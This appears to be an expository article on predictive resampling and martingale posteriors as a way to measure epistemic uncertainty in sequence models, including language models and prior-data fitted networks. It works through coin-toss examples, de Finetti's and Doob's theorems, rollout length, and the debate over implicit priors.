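# Predictive resampling and martingale posteriors for measuring language model uncertainty

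## What a single prediction leaves out

Predictive resampling is a statistical method for measuring how much of a model's uncertainty comes from having seen too little data. It works with any model that reads a series of observations and gives probabilities for the next one, including large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and some newer models for tables of data. The model continues the series many times with simulated data, and the differences between the continuations give a probability distribution called a martingale posterior. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics, which describes knowledge of an unknown quantity by a probability distribution and revises that distribution as evidence comes in. Language models already give a probability for everything they predict, but a further measure of uncertainty is needed because the same probability can reflect quite different states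 of knowledge.

### Learning from a prompt

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a great deal of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, found that GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, could often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt (the text it receives as input). The parameters, also known as weights, stayed as they were. This is in-context learning: making predictions from examples in the prompt, with the model's weights unchanged. A very short prompt is enough to illustrate it:

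> Toss 1: heads. Toss 2: tails. Toss 3: heads. Toss 4:

At this point the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose it gives 0.6 to "heads" and 0.4 to "tails". These probabilities for the next observation, given the data so far, are the model's *predictive distribution*. In most applications each example pairs an input with an answer, such as an English word with its French translation. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) writes such a prompt as $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n),x_{n+1}$, which is $n$ complete examples followed by a new input without an answer. The coin prompt has only answers, which keeps the arithmetic short.

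A model may not treat the three tosses as evidence about a coin. It might just repeat the latest outcome, but a sensible estimate of how often the coin lands heads requires combining all three tosses. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that separates copying a nearby example from combining information across the whole prompt. The results suggest that in-context learning does not develop as one uniform ability.

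### Two kinds of uncertainty

The fourth toss can't be predicted with certainty for two reasons. First, tosses are random, even to someone who knows the coin's exact tendency. This is *aleatoric uncertainty*, which remains however much data one sees. Second, three tosses are too few to tell a fair coin from one that favours heads. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, which more data of the same kind would remove. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare the coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili might give each answer a probability of 50%, as for a fair coin, but a dictionary would settle the question.

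The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what counts as data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes of objects that overlap when one feature is measured but separate when a second is added. Some of the apparently irreducible noise was due to the missing measurement. Adding the second feature lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because the larger model needs more data to fit.

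Researchers also disagree about the terms. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, list definitions of epistemic uncertainty that range from the number of plausible models, through disagreement among models, to the sparseness of training data near an input. They argue that common measures do not cleanly separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in practice. In their test with five image classifiers, the epistemic measure rose along with the aleatoric one. The definition based on "more data of the same kind" is narrower than most of these. For example, it leaves out the possibility that the model is of the wrong type, which more tosses might never reveal.

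### A coin of unknown bias

Let $\theta$ be the coin's bias, meaning its probability of landing heads. A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for $\theta$ before any tosses. It adds a *likelihood*, the probability of the observed tosses for each possible value of $\theta$. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. This gives the *posterior*, the distribution for $\theta$ after the tosses. The FDA, the US drug regulator, uses the same terms in its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which describes the posterior as a summary of what one knows about a parameter once the study data are in.

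For coins there is a standard choice, the Beta-Bernoulli model, which Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, also use to introduce the two uncertainties. Each toss is a Bernoulli variable, which is 1 (heads) with probability $\theta$ and 0 (tails) otherwise. The prior is a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two adjustable numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With $\alpha=\beta=1$ the curve is flat and every bias is equally probable. Updating is then a matter of counting. After $n$ tosses with $s$ heads, the posterior is

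$$\theta \mid \text{data} \;\sim\; \text{Beta}(\alpha+s,\ \beta+n-s).$$

A Bayesian model predicts the next toss by averaging $\theta$ over this posterior. The result is called the *posterior predictive distribution*, and its probability of heads is $(\alpha+s)/(\alpha+\beta+n)$. With a flat prior and two heads in three tosses, this probability is $3/5$, the same as the 0.6 in the prompt above.

Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, attribute the aleatoric uncertainty in this model to the likelihood and the epistemic uncertainty to the posterior. The posterior narrows as tosses accumulate, with its variance shrinking roughly in proportion to $1/n$, but the likelihood does not narrow. Take a second record, of 299 heads and 199 tails, again with a flat prior. The predicted probability of heads is $300/500$, again exactly 0.6, so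 someone who saw only the prediction could not tell which record it came from. But the middle 95% of the posterior runs from about 0.19 to 0.93 after the first record's three tosses, and from about 0.56 to 0.64 after the second record's 498.

### Two coins with the same forecast

Before the first toss, a coin known to be fair and a coin whose bias is wholly unknown, with a flat prior, both have probability $1/2$ of landing heads. Hüllermeier and Waegeman discuss this pair and remark that the epistemic uncertainty about the second coin has been "averaged out". A single toss has only two outcomes, so its distribution is determined by one number, the average of $\theta$, and every posterior with the same average gives the same forecast. Making that number more accurate would not help distinguish the coins, because it is already right for both.

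If a coin's bias $\theta$ is known, the probability of two heads in two tosses is $\theta^2$, which is $1/4$ for the fair coin. For the unknown coin, we average $\theta^2$ over all biases from 0 to 1, which gives $1/3$.

| Two tosses | Certainly fair coin | Coin of unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| heads, tails | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| tails, heads | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| tails, tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |

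The unknown coin tends to repeat itself, because a first head is evidence of a bias towards heads. After one head, the probability of another rises from $1/2$ to $2/3$, while for the fair coin it stays put. The excess in the top row has an exact meaning:

$$\tfrac13-\tfrac14 \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\theta^2]-(\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2 \;=\; \mathrm{Var}(\theta) \;=\; \tfrac1{12},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the distribution of $\theta$. It is the variance of the bias, and so a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The variance of a single toss is $1/4$ for either coin. For the fair coin all of it is aleatoric; for the unknown coin $1/6$ is aleatoric and $1/12$ epistemic.

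The coin is a special case of a general result. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, consider a model that predicts two independent answers to the same question and can use one answer when predicting the other. If its probabilities for pairs are calibrated, meaning that they match the actual frequencies, then the improvement from using the first answer measures the uncertainty due to missing knowledge. For a given answer, this measure is the answer's probability multiplied by the increase in that probability after the model is given the same answer once. With the unknown coin, that is $\tfrac12(\tfrac23-\tfrac12)$, or $1/12$ again. Training such a model requires two answers to each question, but *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) points out that the vast majority of datasets have one outcome for each input, and that a model trained on those can estimate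 only the total uncertainty. A series of tosses of one coin avoids this problem because every toss after the first is another answer to the same question.

Pairs of tosses do not fully identify the distribution of the bias either. A coin whose bias is either about 0.21 or about 0.79, with equal probability, has the same variance of $1/12$ as the flat prior and produces the same table. The two also give the same forecasts for three tosses. They first differ at four tosses, where the probability of all heads is $7/36$ for this coin and $1/5$ under the flat prior. In general, the probability of $k$ heads in a row is the average of $\theta^k$, and the averages for all $k$ together determine the distribution of $\theta$. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) state in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that, for models in general, samples of the next outcome alone cannot identify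 the distribution of the bias, but samples of whole sequences can.

### What the distinction is for

Some decisions depend directly on joint predictions, which are predictions about several outcomes together. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) describes a service that must recommend two of four films to a viewer without knowing which of two types the viewer belongs to. Two of the films each have a 62% chance of pleasing the viewer. The other two each have only a 50% chance, but one suits the first type almost perfectly and the other suits the second. If the service judges each film separately, it will recommend the 62% films, and there is a more than one in ten chance that the viewer will like neither. If it recommends the two 50% films together, the viewer will almost certainly like at least one. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021)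 proves that a model can make good single predictions and still, in some decision problems, lead to choices no better than random guessing.

More often, the distinction matters because one can choose between acting now and waiting. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede to the purely probabilistic view that the source of the doubt may be irrelevant if a decision must be made at once. When one can collect more data, it is better to collect them where epistemic uncertainty is high; Fortini and colleagues note that automated searches guided by total uncertainty waste trials on regions that are merely noisy. A system can also defer to a person, who is helped by knowing whether to look for more information or accept a risk that information won't reduce. In clinical trials, the question is whether to stop early. The tutorial review *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory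 setting* describes interim analyses that use the patients seen so far to calculate the probability of a convincing result if the trial runs to its full size. *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* reports a study of the blood thinner heparin in critically ill COVID-19 patients that stopped under a related rule, once the posterior probability that any benefit fell below a set threshold was at least 95%. Falck and colleagues imagine a language model filling in the data for a trial's missing patients.

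### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

So far we have started with the bias $\theta$ and derived the probabilities of the tosses from it. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti goes the other way, from predictions about observable things to a hidden parameter. It requires the sequence to be *exchangeable*, which means that its probability does not depend on the order of its items. The tosses of the unknown coin meet this condition, since heads-tails and tails-heads both have probability $1/6$, and the probability of any longer sequence of a given length depends only on the number of heads. The tosses are not independent, however, because each one changes the forecast for the next.

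De Finetti's theorem holds that any endless exchangeable sequence behaves as though someone had first drawn a hidden $\theta$ from a prior and then generated every item independently given that $\theta$. In symbols,

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i\mid\theta)\;\pi(d\theta)\qquad\text{for every } n,$$

where $\pi$ is the prior and the integral averages over it. For coins, $\theta$ is a number between 0 and 1; for richer data it may have to be an entire probability distribution. "Endless" is a real condition. Two draws without replacement from an urn with one white and one black ball are exchangeable, but the second always differs from the first, and no mixture of coins does that.

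The hidden draw need not be a real event. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, give the example of an urn whose mix of colours is unknown but fixed, not drawn from a prior. Exchangeability expresses how an observer uses the information in the draws, and the prior follows from this. Which units can sensibly be reordered also depends on the data. Ye and Namkoong apply exchangeability to whole documents or question-answer pairs, because the order of the tokens within them matters.

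The second half of the theorem, which matters more here, is that the share of heads in an endless exchangeable series of tosses settles on a limit, and this limit is $\theta$. An observer who saw the whole series would know the bias exactly, so uncertainty about $\theta$ is uncertainty about where the share of heads will end up. Ye and Namkoong start from this idea and treat epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about data not yet seen.

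A language model predicts one token at a time, but it can add its own prediction to the prompt and predict again. Multiplying the successive probabilities gives a joint prediction for a series of any length. If those joint predictions are exchangeable, de Finetti's theorem shows that they imply a prior and a posterior, even though nobody specified either. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, ask what these are for transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Imagined tosses add no information about the real coin. They can at most reveal what the model's predictions already imply, and a trained network may well violate exchangeability. Can data that a model imagines still reveal its epistemic uncertainty?

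## How imagined future data yields a posterior

Ten flips of a coin leave its bias uncertain because all later flips are missing. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2022) builds on this idea to give a general method for any quantity that the complete population would determine. For the coin, the method puts a probability distribution on the missing flips, given the flips already seen, whereas a standard analysis would put a prior on the bias. Each possible completion of the record has its own frequency of heads, and the distribution of those frequencies is the posterior for the bias.

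The premise that complete data would determine the quantity goes back to a 1922 paper by the statistician R. A. Fisher, according to Draper and Guo (2023) in *Contribution to the discussion of "Martingale posterior distributions"*. The premise does not always hold. In *Discussion of Martingale Posterior Distributions*, Rossell (2023) points to regressions in which the analyst keeps adding terms as data arrive, so that the coefficients always far outnumber the observations. Some uncertainty then remains even with endless data, which would not happen with a coin's bias.

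### The algorithm

Fong and colleagues call their procedure predictive resampling. It needs the $n$ real observations, a rule that gives a predictive distribution after any sequence of observations, and a formula for the quantity of interest.

1. Compute the predictive distribution from the data so far.
2. Draw one value from it at random.
3. Append that value to the data as though it were real.
4. Repeat until there are $m$ generated values.
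5. Compute the quantity of interest on the completed dataset and record it.
6. Return to the $n$ real observations and start again, until there are $B$ recorded values.

One pass through the first five steps is a *rollout*. A histogram of the $B$ recorded values approximates the *finite martingale posterior*, which gives any range $A$ the probability

$$\Pi_m(\theta\in A\mid y_{1:n})=\int \mathbf{1}\{\theta(y_{1:n+m})\in A\}\prod_{i=n+1}^{n+m}p(y_i\mid y_{1:i-1})\,dy_{n+1:n+m}.$$

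The product is the probability of one continuation, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the quantity computed on that continuation lies in $A$ and 0 otherwise. The martingale posterior itself is the limit as $m \to \infty$. Fong and colleagues use $m=5000$ by default in their experiments and usually draw $B=1000$ rollouts.

The method depends on adding each drawn value to the data before drawing the next. If the forecast probability of heads after ten flips were 0.583 and the computer drew every later flip from that fixed forecast, the law of large numbers would bring the frequency of heads in every long rollout close to 0.583, and the rollouts would show no uncertainty. With updating, an early run of heads raises the probability of further heads, so different rollouts settle on different frequencies.

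### The Bayesian bootstrap

Under the simplest rule, the next value copies one of the observations already in the data, each with the same probability. *From General Bayesian updating to Martingale Posteriors and back again* (Holmes, 2025) uses the example of five children who are 120, 125, 130, 135 and 140 cm tall, where the aim is to learn the median height in the population. The rule works like an urn that starts with one ball for each child, marked with the child's height. After each draw, the ball goes back in along with a duplicate. If the first draw is 135, the urn then holds six balls, two of them marked 135, so the probability of drawing 135 rises from 1/5 to 1/3.

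Probabilists call this a Pólya urn. As the draws continue, the shares of the five heights settle on limits that differ from one run to the next. These limits follow a Dirichlet distribution with all its parameters equal to 1, which means that every way of dividing the whole into five shares is equally probable. Because this distribution is known, a computer can draw the five shares directly and take the weighted median, without simulating the urn. This method is the *Bayesian bootstrap*, which Donald Rubin introduced in 1981. For these heights, the exact posterior probability is 3/8 that the median is 130 cm, 1/4 each for 125 and 135, and 1/16 each for 120 and 140.

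Bradley Efron's better-known bootstrap also draws from the observed values, but it draws only $n$ times and does not add an extra copy of each drawn value to the pool. It measures how much an estimate would vary across other samples of the same size. The Bayesian version keeps the observed sample fixed and varies the rest of the population.

The urn can only produce values already in the data, which is a weakness. After ten heads in ten flips, it would generate heads forever, and the posterior would show no uncertainty about the coin. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would still give tails a probability of 1/12 on the next flip. For continuous data, Fong and colleagues replace the duplicate ball with a smooth bump of probability around the new value, so that nearby values become more likely too.

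### The martingale property

Since imagined flips add no information, they should on average leave the forecast where it was. Write $P_i(y)$ for the predicted probability, after $i$ observations, that the next value is at most $y$. The *martingale property* is the requirement that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P_{i+1}(y)\mid y_{1:i}\big]=P_i(y)\qquad\text{for every } y \text{ and every } i\ge n,$$

where the average is over the next value, drawn from $P_i$ itself. A coin with 6 heads in 10 flips and a uniform prior has this property. The forecast for heads is $7/12$. An imagined head would move it to $8/13$ and an imagined tail to $7/13$, and the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is

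$$\tfrac{7}{12}\cdot\tfrac{8}{13}+\tfrac{5}{12}\cdot\tfrac{7}{13}=\tfrac{91}{156}=\tfrac{7}{12}.$$

An equivalent condition is that the future data are *conditionally identically distributed* (c.i.d.), meaning that, given the data so far, every future observation has the same distribution as the next one. Every exchangeable sequence is c.i.d., but a c.i.d. sequence need not be exchangeable. Fong and colleagues can therefore use prediction rules that don't correspond to any ordinary Bayesian model.

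The martingale property guarantees that the forecast in each rollout settles down. A martingale is a fair game, and the proof treats the forecast as a price. Suppose a gambler buys whenever the forecast for heads is below 0.4 and sells once it rises above 0.6. Each sale makes a profit of at least 0.2, and the gambler can lose at most 0.4, on a last purchase that never recovers. Because the game is fair, the expected total profit is zero, so the expected number of profitable rounds is at most $0.4/0.2=2$. The forecast therefore can't keep crossing that gap forever. The same argument works for any two levels, however close together, so the forecast converges with probability one. The forecast must be bounded for this to work, because if the price had no floor, the gambler's possible loss would have no limit.

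Fong and colleagues also note that the average of the limits over all rollouts equals the original forecast $P_n$, so resampling adds spread without shifting the centre. They add that the frequencies in the generated data converge to the same limit as the forecasts, so the answer can be computed from either. The martingale property is sufficient for a valid posterior but not necessary. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (Battiston and Cappello, 2025) uses weaker conditions, and *TabMGP* (2025) calls the name "martingale posterior" a misnomer for that reason.

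### Doob's theorem

For Bayesian models, a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949 shows that the limits have the right distribution, which convergence alone does not guarantee. If the prediction rule is the posterior predictive distribution of a Bayesian model in which each parameter value gives a different distribution of data, the limit of a rollout is distributed exactly as the model's posterior.

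We can simulate future flips from such a model in two ways. The first is to draw a bias $\theta$ from the posterior and flip a coin with that bias forever. The second is to draw each flip from the posterior predictive distribution, updating after every flip, without choosing a $\theta$. Both methods give every sequence of flips the same probability, because the second splits the joint probability into a product of one-step forecasts. Under the first method, the frequency of heads converges to the drawn $\theta$, so the limiting frequency follows the posterior distribution. The limiting frequency under the second method must therefore follow the posterior too.

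Fong and colleagues illustrate this with ten observations from a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. A normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1 gives a posterior for the mean centred at 1.84 with variance $1/11$. They generated 1,000 further observations in each rollout and tracked the posterior mean. The paths levelled off at different values, and the distribution of their endpoints was very close to the exact posterior.

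### How long a rollout must be

A real rollout has to stop, and the error from stopping depends on what one computes at the end. Take the coin with 6 heads in 10 flips and a uniform prior again. Its posterior is $\text{Beta}(7,5)$, with mean $\mu=7/12\approx0.583$ and variance

$$V=\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{13}=\frac{35}{1872}\approx 0.0187,$$

which makes the standard deviation 0.137. Let $K$ be the number of heads among $m$ generated flips. For a given bias $\theta$, $K$ has mean $m\theta$ and variance $m\theta(1-\theta)$. The total variance of $K$ is the average of that variance plus the variance of that mean. Since $\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]=\mu(1-\mu)-V=13V-V=12V$,

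$$\mathrm{Var}(K)=12mV+m^2V=m(12+m)V.$$

After the generated flips, the updated prediction for the next flip is $(7+K)/(12+m)$. Dividing $\mathrm{Var}(K)$ by $(12+m)^2$ gives its variance across rollouts, and dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of $K/m$, the frequency of heads among the generated flips alone:

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{7+K}{12+m}\right)=\frac{m}{12+m}\,V,\qquad \mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{K}{m}\right)=\frac{12+m}{m}\,V.$$

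The algorithm above uses a third option, the frequency over real and generated flips together, $(6+K)/(10+m)$. The table shows each variance as a multiple of the true posterior variance.

| Generated flips $m$ | Updated prediction | Generated flips alone | Real and generated flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 108 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.93 |
| 5,000 | 0.998 | 1.002 | 0.998 |

With 12 generated flips, the variance across rollouts is half the true variance $V$ if it is computed from the updated predictions, and double if it is computed from the frequencies in the generated flips. With 108 flips, both estimates are within about 11% of $V$. The updated prediction varies too little because it has not converged. After $m$ more flips, the posterior would still have an average variance of $12V/(12+m)$. The frequency varies too much because it includes aleatoric noise from the $m$ tosses,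 which adds $12V/m$.

The number 12 is the ten real flips plus two more for the uniform prior, which counts as two flips. Longer records therefore need longer rollouts. For the record of 498 flips in the previous section, the number is 500 instead of 12, and reaching the accuracy of the table's second row would take 4,500 generated flips. Battaglia, Cortinovis and colleagues (2026) find more generally in *Variational predictive resampling* that the generated data must outnumber the real data by an ever larger factor as $n$ grows.

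In some models, the variance lost by stopping a rollout early can be restored. *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (Agnoletto, Rigon and Dunson, 2026) derives the exact loss for regression. When the prior is weak and the completed dataset is ten times the size of the real one, roughly a tenth of the variance is lost. The paper restores it by adding normal noise of the right size to every draw. This requires a formula for the size of the noise, which the paper's regression rule provides but a neural network's predictions generally do not.

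### Choosing what to compute

The quantity of interest does not have to be a parameter of the model that makes the predictions. Fong and colleagues define it through a loss function $\ell(\theta,y)$, which measures how badly a value $\theta$ fits an observation $y$. The target is the value with the smallest average loss over the whole population $F_0$:

$$\theta_0=\arg\min_\theta\int \ell(\theta,y)\,dF_0(y).$$

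Minimising squared error $(\theta-y)^2$ over the population gives its mean, and minimising absolute error $|\theta-y|$ gives its median. Minimising the negative log-likelihood of a family of distributions gives the member closest to the population, even if the population lies outside the family. At the end of each rollout, the analyst minimises the same loss over the completed dataset. In a regression, for example, the analyst could fit a straight line by least squares to the real and generated points and record its slope. The posterior is then for that one slope, even if the predictions come from a neural network with millions of weights.

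A finite list of values has no smooth density, so quantities such as the number of peaks can't be computed from it. In such cases Fong and colleagues use the predictive distribution at the end of the rollout in place of the completed data. They did this for the velocities of 82 galaxies, where the number of peaks indicates how the galaxies cluster. Their rule favoured four peaks, while a standard Bayesian mixture model favoured five. Predictive resampling can't show which rule to trust because it only measures how uncertain a conclusion is under one prediction rule.

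### Inputs as well as outcomes

A clinical dataset pairs each patient's measurements $x$ with a treatment outcome $y$. A model that predicts only $y$ from $x$ can't continue such a dataset on its own, because it can't generate the next patient's measurements. If the experimenter fixed the inputs in advance, the rollout can use the next ones on the list. Otherwise, one can model inputs and outcomes together and generate both, or resample the observed inputs with a bootstrap and generate only the outcomes. Battaglia and colleagues describe this resampling as the usual practice.

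Fong and colleagues tried both predicting inputs and outcomes together and predicting only the outcomes. With many input variables, predicting only the outcomes was faster and more accurate, probably because errors in modelling the inputs made the joint predictions worse. But far from the observed data, the uncertainty estimates from this approach were sensitive to how the researchers generated the inputs, and did not always grow with distance as they should.

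The choice of inputs matters less in the linear regressions of Agnoletto and colleagues. With their recommended setting and under mild conditions, neither the mean nor the covariance of the posterior depends on the distribution of the future inputs. They also generate one sequence of inputs and reuse it in every rollout, so the slow part of the calculation runs only once. In a test with 150 observations and 50 coefficients, this cut the time for 10,000 rollouts from about 6 seconds to 0.08 seconds and gave nearly the same posterior.

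### The cost

Predictive resampling takes $B\times m$ predictions, which is five million with the defaults of Fong and colleagues. The rollouts are independent and can run in parallel, but the steps within each rollout must run in order. The computation is fast if a short formula updates the forecast. For the galaxy data, Fong and colleagues needed about 2 seconds for 1,000 rollouts. The mixture model took 25 seconds with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the standard way to draw from a posterior, but it ran on an ordinary processor and their method ran on a graphics processor. Rossell doubts that predictive resampling is faster in general, because finding the loss minimiser for every rollout means solving many optimisation problems.

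For a language model, each generated observation takes at least one model call, and several if it is more than one token long. The prompt also grows with every step. Reducing $m$ saves computation, but $m$ and $B$ control different errors. If the posterior is roughly normal, $B$ rollouts estimate its standard deviation with a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2B}$, or 7% for 100 rollouts and 2% for 1,000. Adding rollouts does not correct the factor-of-two error that comes from stopping at $m=12$.

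Battaglia and colleagues use the method to improve variational inference, an approximation that takes little compute and replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution. This distribution is often too narrow, but it tends to predict new data well, so they run rollouts with its predictions and adjust the approximation slightly after every generated observation. In one test on grouped data with 82 observations, they measured how often 90% intervals contained the true value. For the effects shared by all groups, the rate was 63% for variational inference alone, 90% for their method and 93% for MCMC. Their method also produced almost five times as many independent draws per second as MCMC.

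Other work extends predictive resampling to new kinds of data. *Martingale Posterior Cox Processes* (2026) covers random events whose rate varies, *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation* (2026) covers grouping data into clusters, and *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) covers data that are directions.

### Is the prior gone?

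Fong and colleagues present their framework as doing without the usual prior and likelihood. Fong and Yiu (2024), in *Asymptotics for parametric martingale posteriors*, go further, writing that the predictions can often be chosen in a "completely prior-free manner". Rossell disputed the prior-free reading in the Royal Statistical Society discussion of the original paper, while granting that Fong and colleagues had never claimed it themselves. A posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so dividing a posterior by a likelihood recovers the implicit prior.

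The urn rule gives an example of such a hidden prior. For 6 heads in 10 flips, its posterior is $\text{Beta}(6,4)$, with density proportional to $\theta^5(1-\theta)^3$. Dividing by the likelihood, $\theta^6(1-\theta)^4$, leaves $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, which is highest near 0 and 1 and lowest at a fair coin. Few people would choose that prior on purpose. In Rossell's example, which used 100 flips of a fair coin, the implied prior put little weight near the true value of 0.5. Rossell adds that the implied prior in this framework depends on the data. The framework therefore loses coherence, the guarantee that updating on the data piece by piece gives the same result as updating on all of it at once.

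The prior's influence also enters through the speed at which the forecast responds to new data. Consider rules of the form

$$p_{i+1}=(1-\alpha_{i+1})\,p_i+\alpha_{i+1}\,y_{i+1},$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast for heads and $y_{i+1}$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Any fixed sequence of weights $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1 satisfies the martingale property. With the uniform prior, the weights after ten flips are $1/13, 1/14, 1/15$ and so on. If they were $1/121, 1/122, 1/123$ and so on, the forecast after ten flips could still be $7/12$, but the posterior would be $\text{Beta}(70,50)$, with a standard deviation of 0.045 instead of 0.137. Fong and colleagues ran into this problem with their own rule for continuous data. Weights of $1/(i+1)$ worked well for estimating the density but gave too little uncertainty in the rollouts, so they adopted weights nearly twice as large.

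They respond that choosing a prediction rule is no more subjective than choosing a likelihood, which every Bayesian must do, and that predictions concern observable things. In a 2025 seminar, Holmes called the prior "a distraction" from the real difference between Bayesian and frequentist inference, and proposed replacing the search for objective priors with a search for objective predictive distributions, for which there are established tests. Holmes also conceded that starting from a rule fitted to all the data violates coherent updating. Rossell, however, finds that priors are often easier to state than predictions. In regression, for example, a prior on the coefficients implies a prior on the share of variation that the model explains, which is easy to interpret.

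Rossell is right that the assumptions remain and that the width of the posterior depends on them. Later papers mostly accept this. Agnoletto and colleagues call the distribution of the limit before any data are observed the "implicit prior", and *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* uses "prior-free" to mean only that nobody specifies a prior on the parameter. But the predictive approach offers a way to check the assumptions, by scoring a rule's forecasts, and how well they adapt, against real sequences of data.

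Starting from predictions also makes the method usable when nobody can write down the prior. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025) does this for networks such as TabPFN, a model for tables of data. A language model has no explicit prior either. Its forecasts, and how quickly they respond to new examples in the prompt, come from training. Doob's theorem applies to these forecasts only if training has made them the predictions of some Bayesian model.

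## Why in-context learning might be Bayesian

Training adjusts a language model's weights so that, across a very large number of sequences, it gives higher probability to whatever comes next. Under certain conditions, this is enough to produce Bayesian predictions. The argument is close to a proof for networks trained on simulated data, but it needs much stronger assumptions for models trained on ordinary text.

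### What log loss rewards

Suppose we train a network on millions of records of coin tosses. For each record, we draw a new bias $\theta$ from a flat prior and toss a coin with that bias. We train the network only on the tosses. About 1/4 of the records start with three heads and 1/5 start with four, so after three heads the next toss is heads about 4/5 of the time. The best prediction after three heads is 0.8, which is also the posterior predictive probability, $(1+3)/(2+3)$. The network can learn this probability from how often heads follows three heads in the training data.

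The same reasoning works for any prior and any kind of data. *Log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the outcome that occurred. Let $P$ be the joint distribution of the training sequences and $Q_\phi$ that of a network with weights $\phi$:

$$P(y_{1:n})=\int\prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i\mid\theta)\,\pi(d\theta),\qquad Q_\phi(y_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^n q_\phi(y_i\mid y_{1:i-1}).$$

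The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from $P$ to $Q_\phi$ is the average of $\log(P/Q_\phi)$ over sequences drawn from $P$. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Aswadi and colleagues start from this divergence, which splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_\phi)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[\log P(y_{1:n})\big]+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^n\log q_\phi(y_i\mid y_{1:i-1})\Big].$$

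Only the last part depends on the weights, and it is the expected log loss. Minimising log loss therefore brings the network's joint distribution as close as possible to $P$. If we also factor $P$ into one-step predictions, the divergence becomes a sum over steps:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_\phi)=\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{y_{1:i-1}\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid y_{1:i-1})\,\|\,q_\phi(\cdot\mid y_{1:i-1})\big)\Big].$$

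No term can be negative, so the sum reaches zero only when every prediction of the network matches the corresponding prediction of $P$. That prediction is

$$P(y_i\mid y_{1:i-1})=\int p(y_i\mid\theta)\,\pi(d\theta\mid y_{1:i-1}),$$

the posterior predictive distribution. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, states the result for prompts made of inputs and answers: the posterior predictive distribution is the unique minimiser of expected log loss. Training on squared error instead would recover only its mean.

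Aswadi and colleagues call a transformer trained on such sequences a *Bayes-filtered transformer*. It equals the ideal predictor only in the limit where the network is flexible enough to represent the posterior predictive distribution, the training data is plentiful enough to stand in for $P$, and the optimiser finds the minimum.

The prompt must also resemble the training sequences. Each term in the sum is an average over prompts drawn from $P$, so predictions after prompts that $P$ almost never produces hardly affect the loss. For example, if every training coin has a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, only about one record in 60 billion will have exactly 50 heads in its first 100 tosses, so training has almost no effect on what the network predicts after such a record. The network also gets its prior from the training data. If the data cover only a handful of tasks, the network may memorise them, and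 its prior may cover no others.

### Prior-data fitted networks

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) turned this argument into a practical tool, the *prior-data fitted network*, which is a Bayes-filtered transformer for exchangeable data. In each training step, a program draws a task from the prior, such as a random smooth curve, and generates a dataset from it. The network receives most of the data points with their labels and predicts the labels of the rest, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the log loss. After training, the network makes predictions for a new dataset in a single pass, with its weights unchanged.

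The prior can be any distribution that a program can sample from, whereas MCMC needs a formula proportional to the posterior. For continuous outcomes, the network outputs a probability for each of many small intervals. Müller and colleagues also left out the usual information about each example's position, so the predictions do not depend on the order of the examples.

They tested the networks on Gaussian processes, which are priors over curves with an exact formula for the posterior predictive distribution. The networks' means and 95% intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and training on more datasets improved the match. When the smoothness of the curves was also unknown, there was no exact formula, but the network still had lower log loss than two standard approximations. It was also more than 200 times as fast as the quicker one and at least 1,000 times as fast as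 the other, a form of MCMC.

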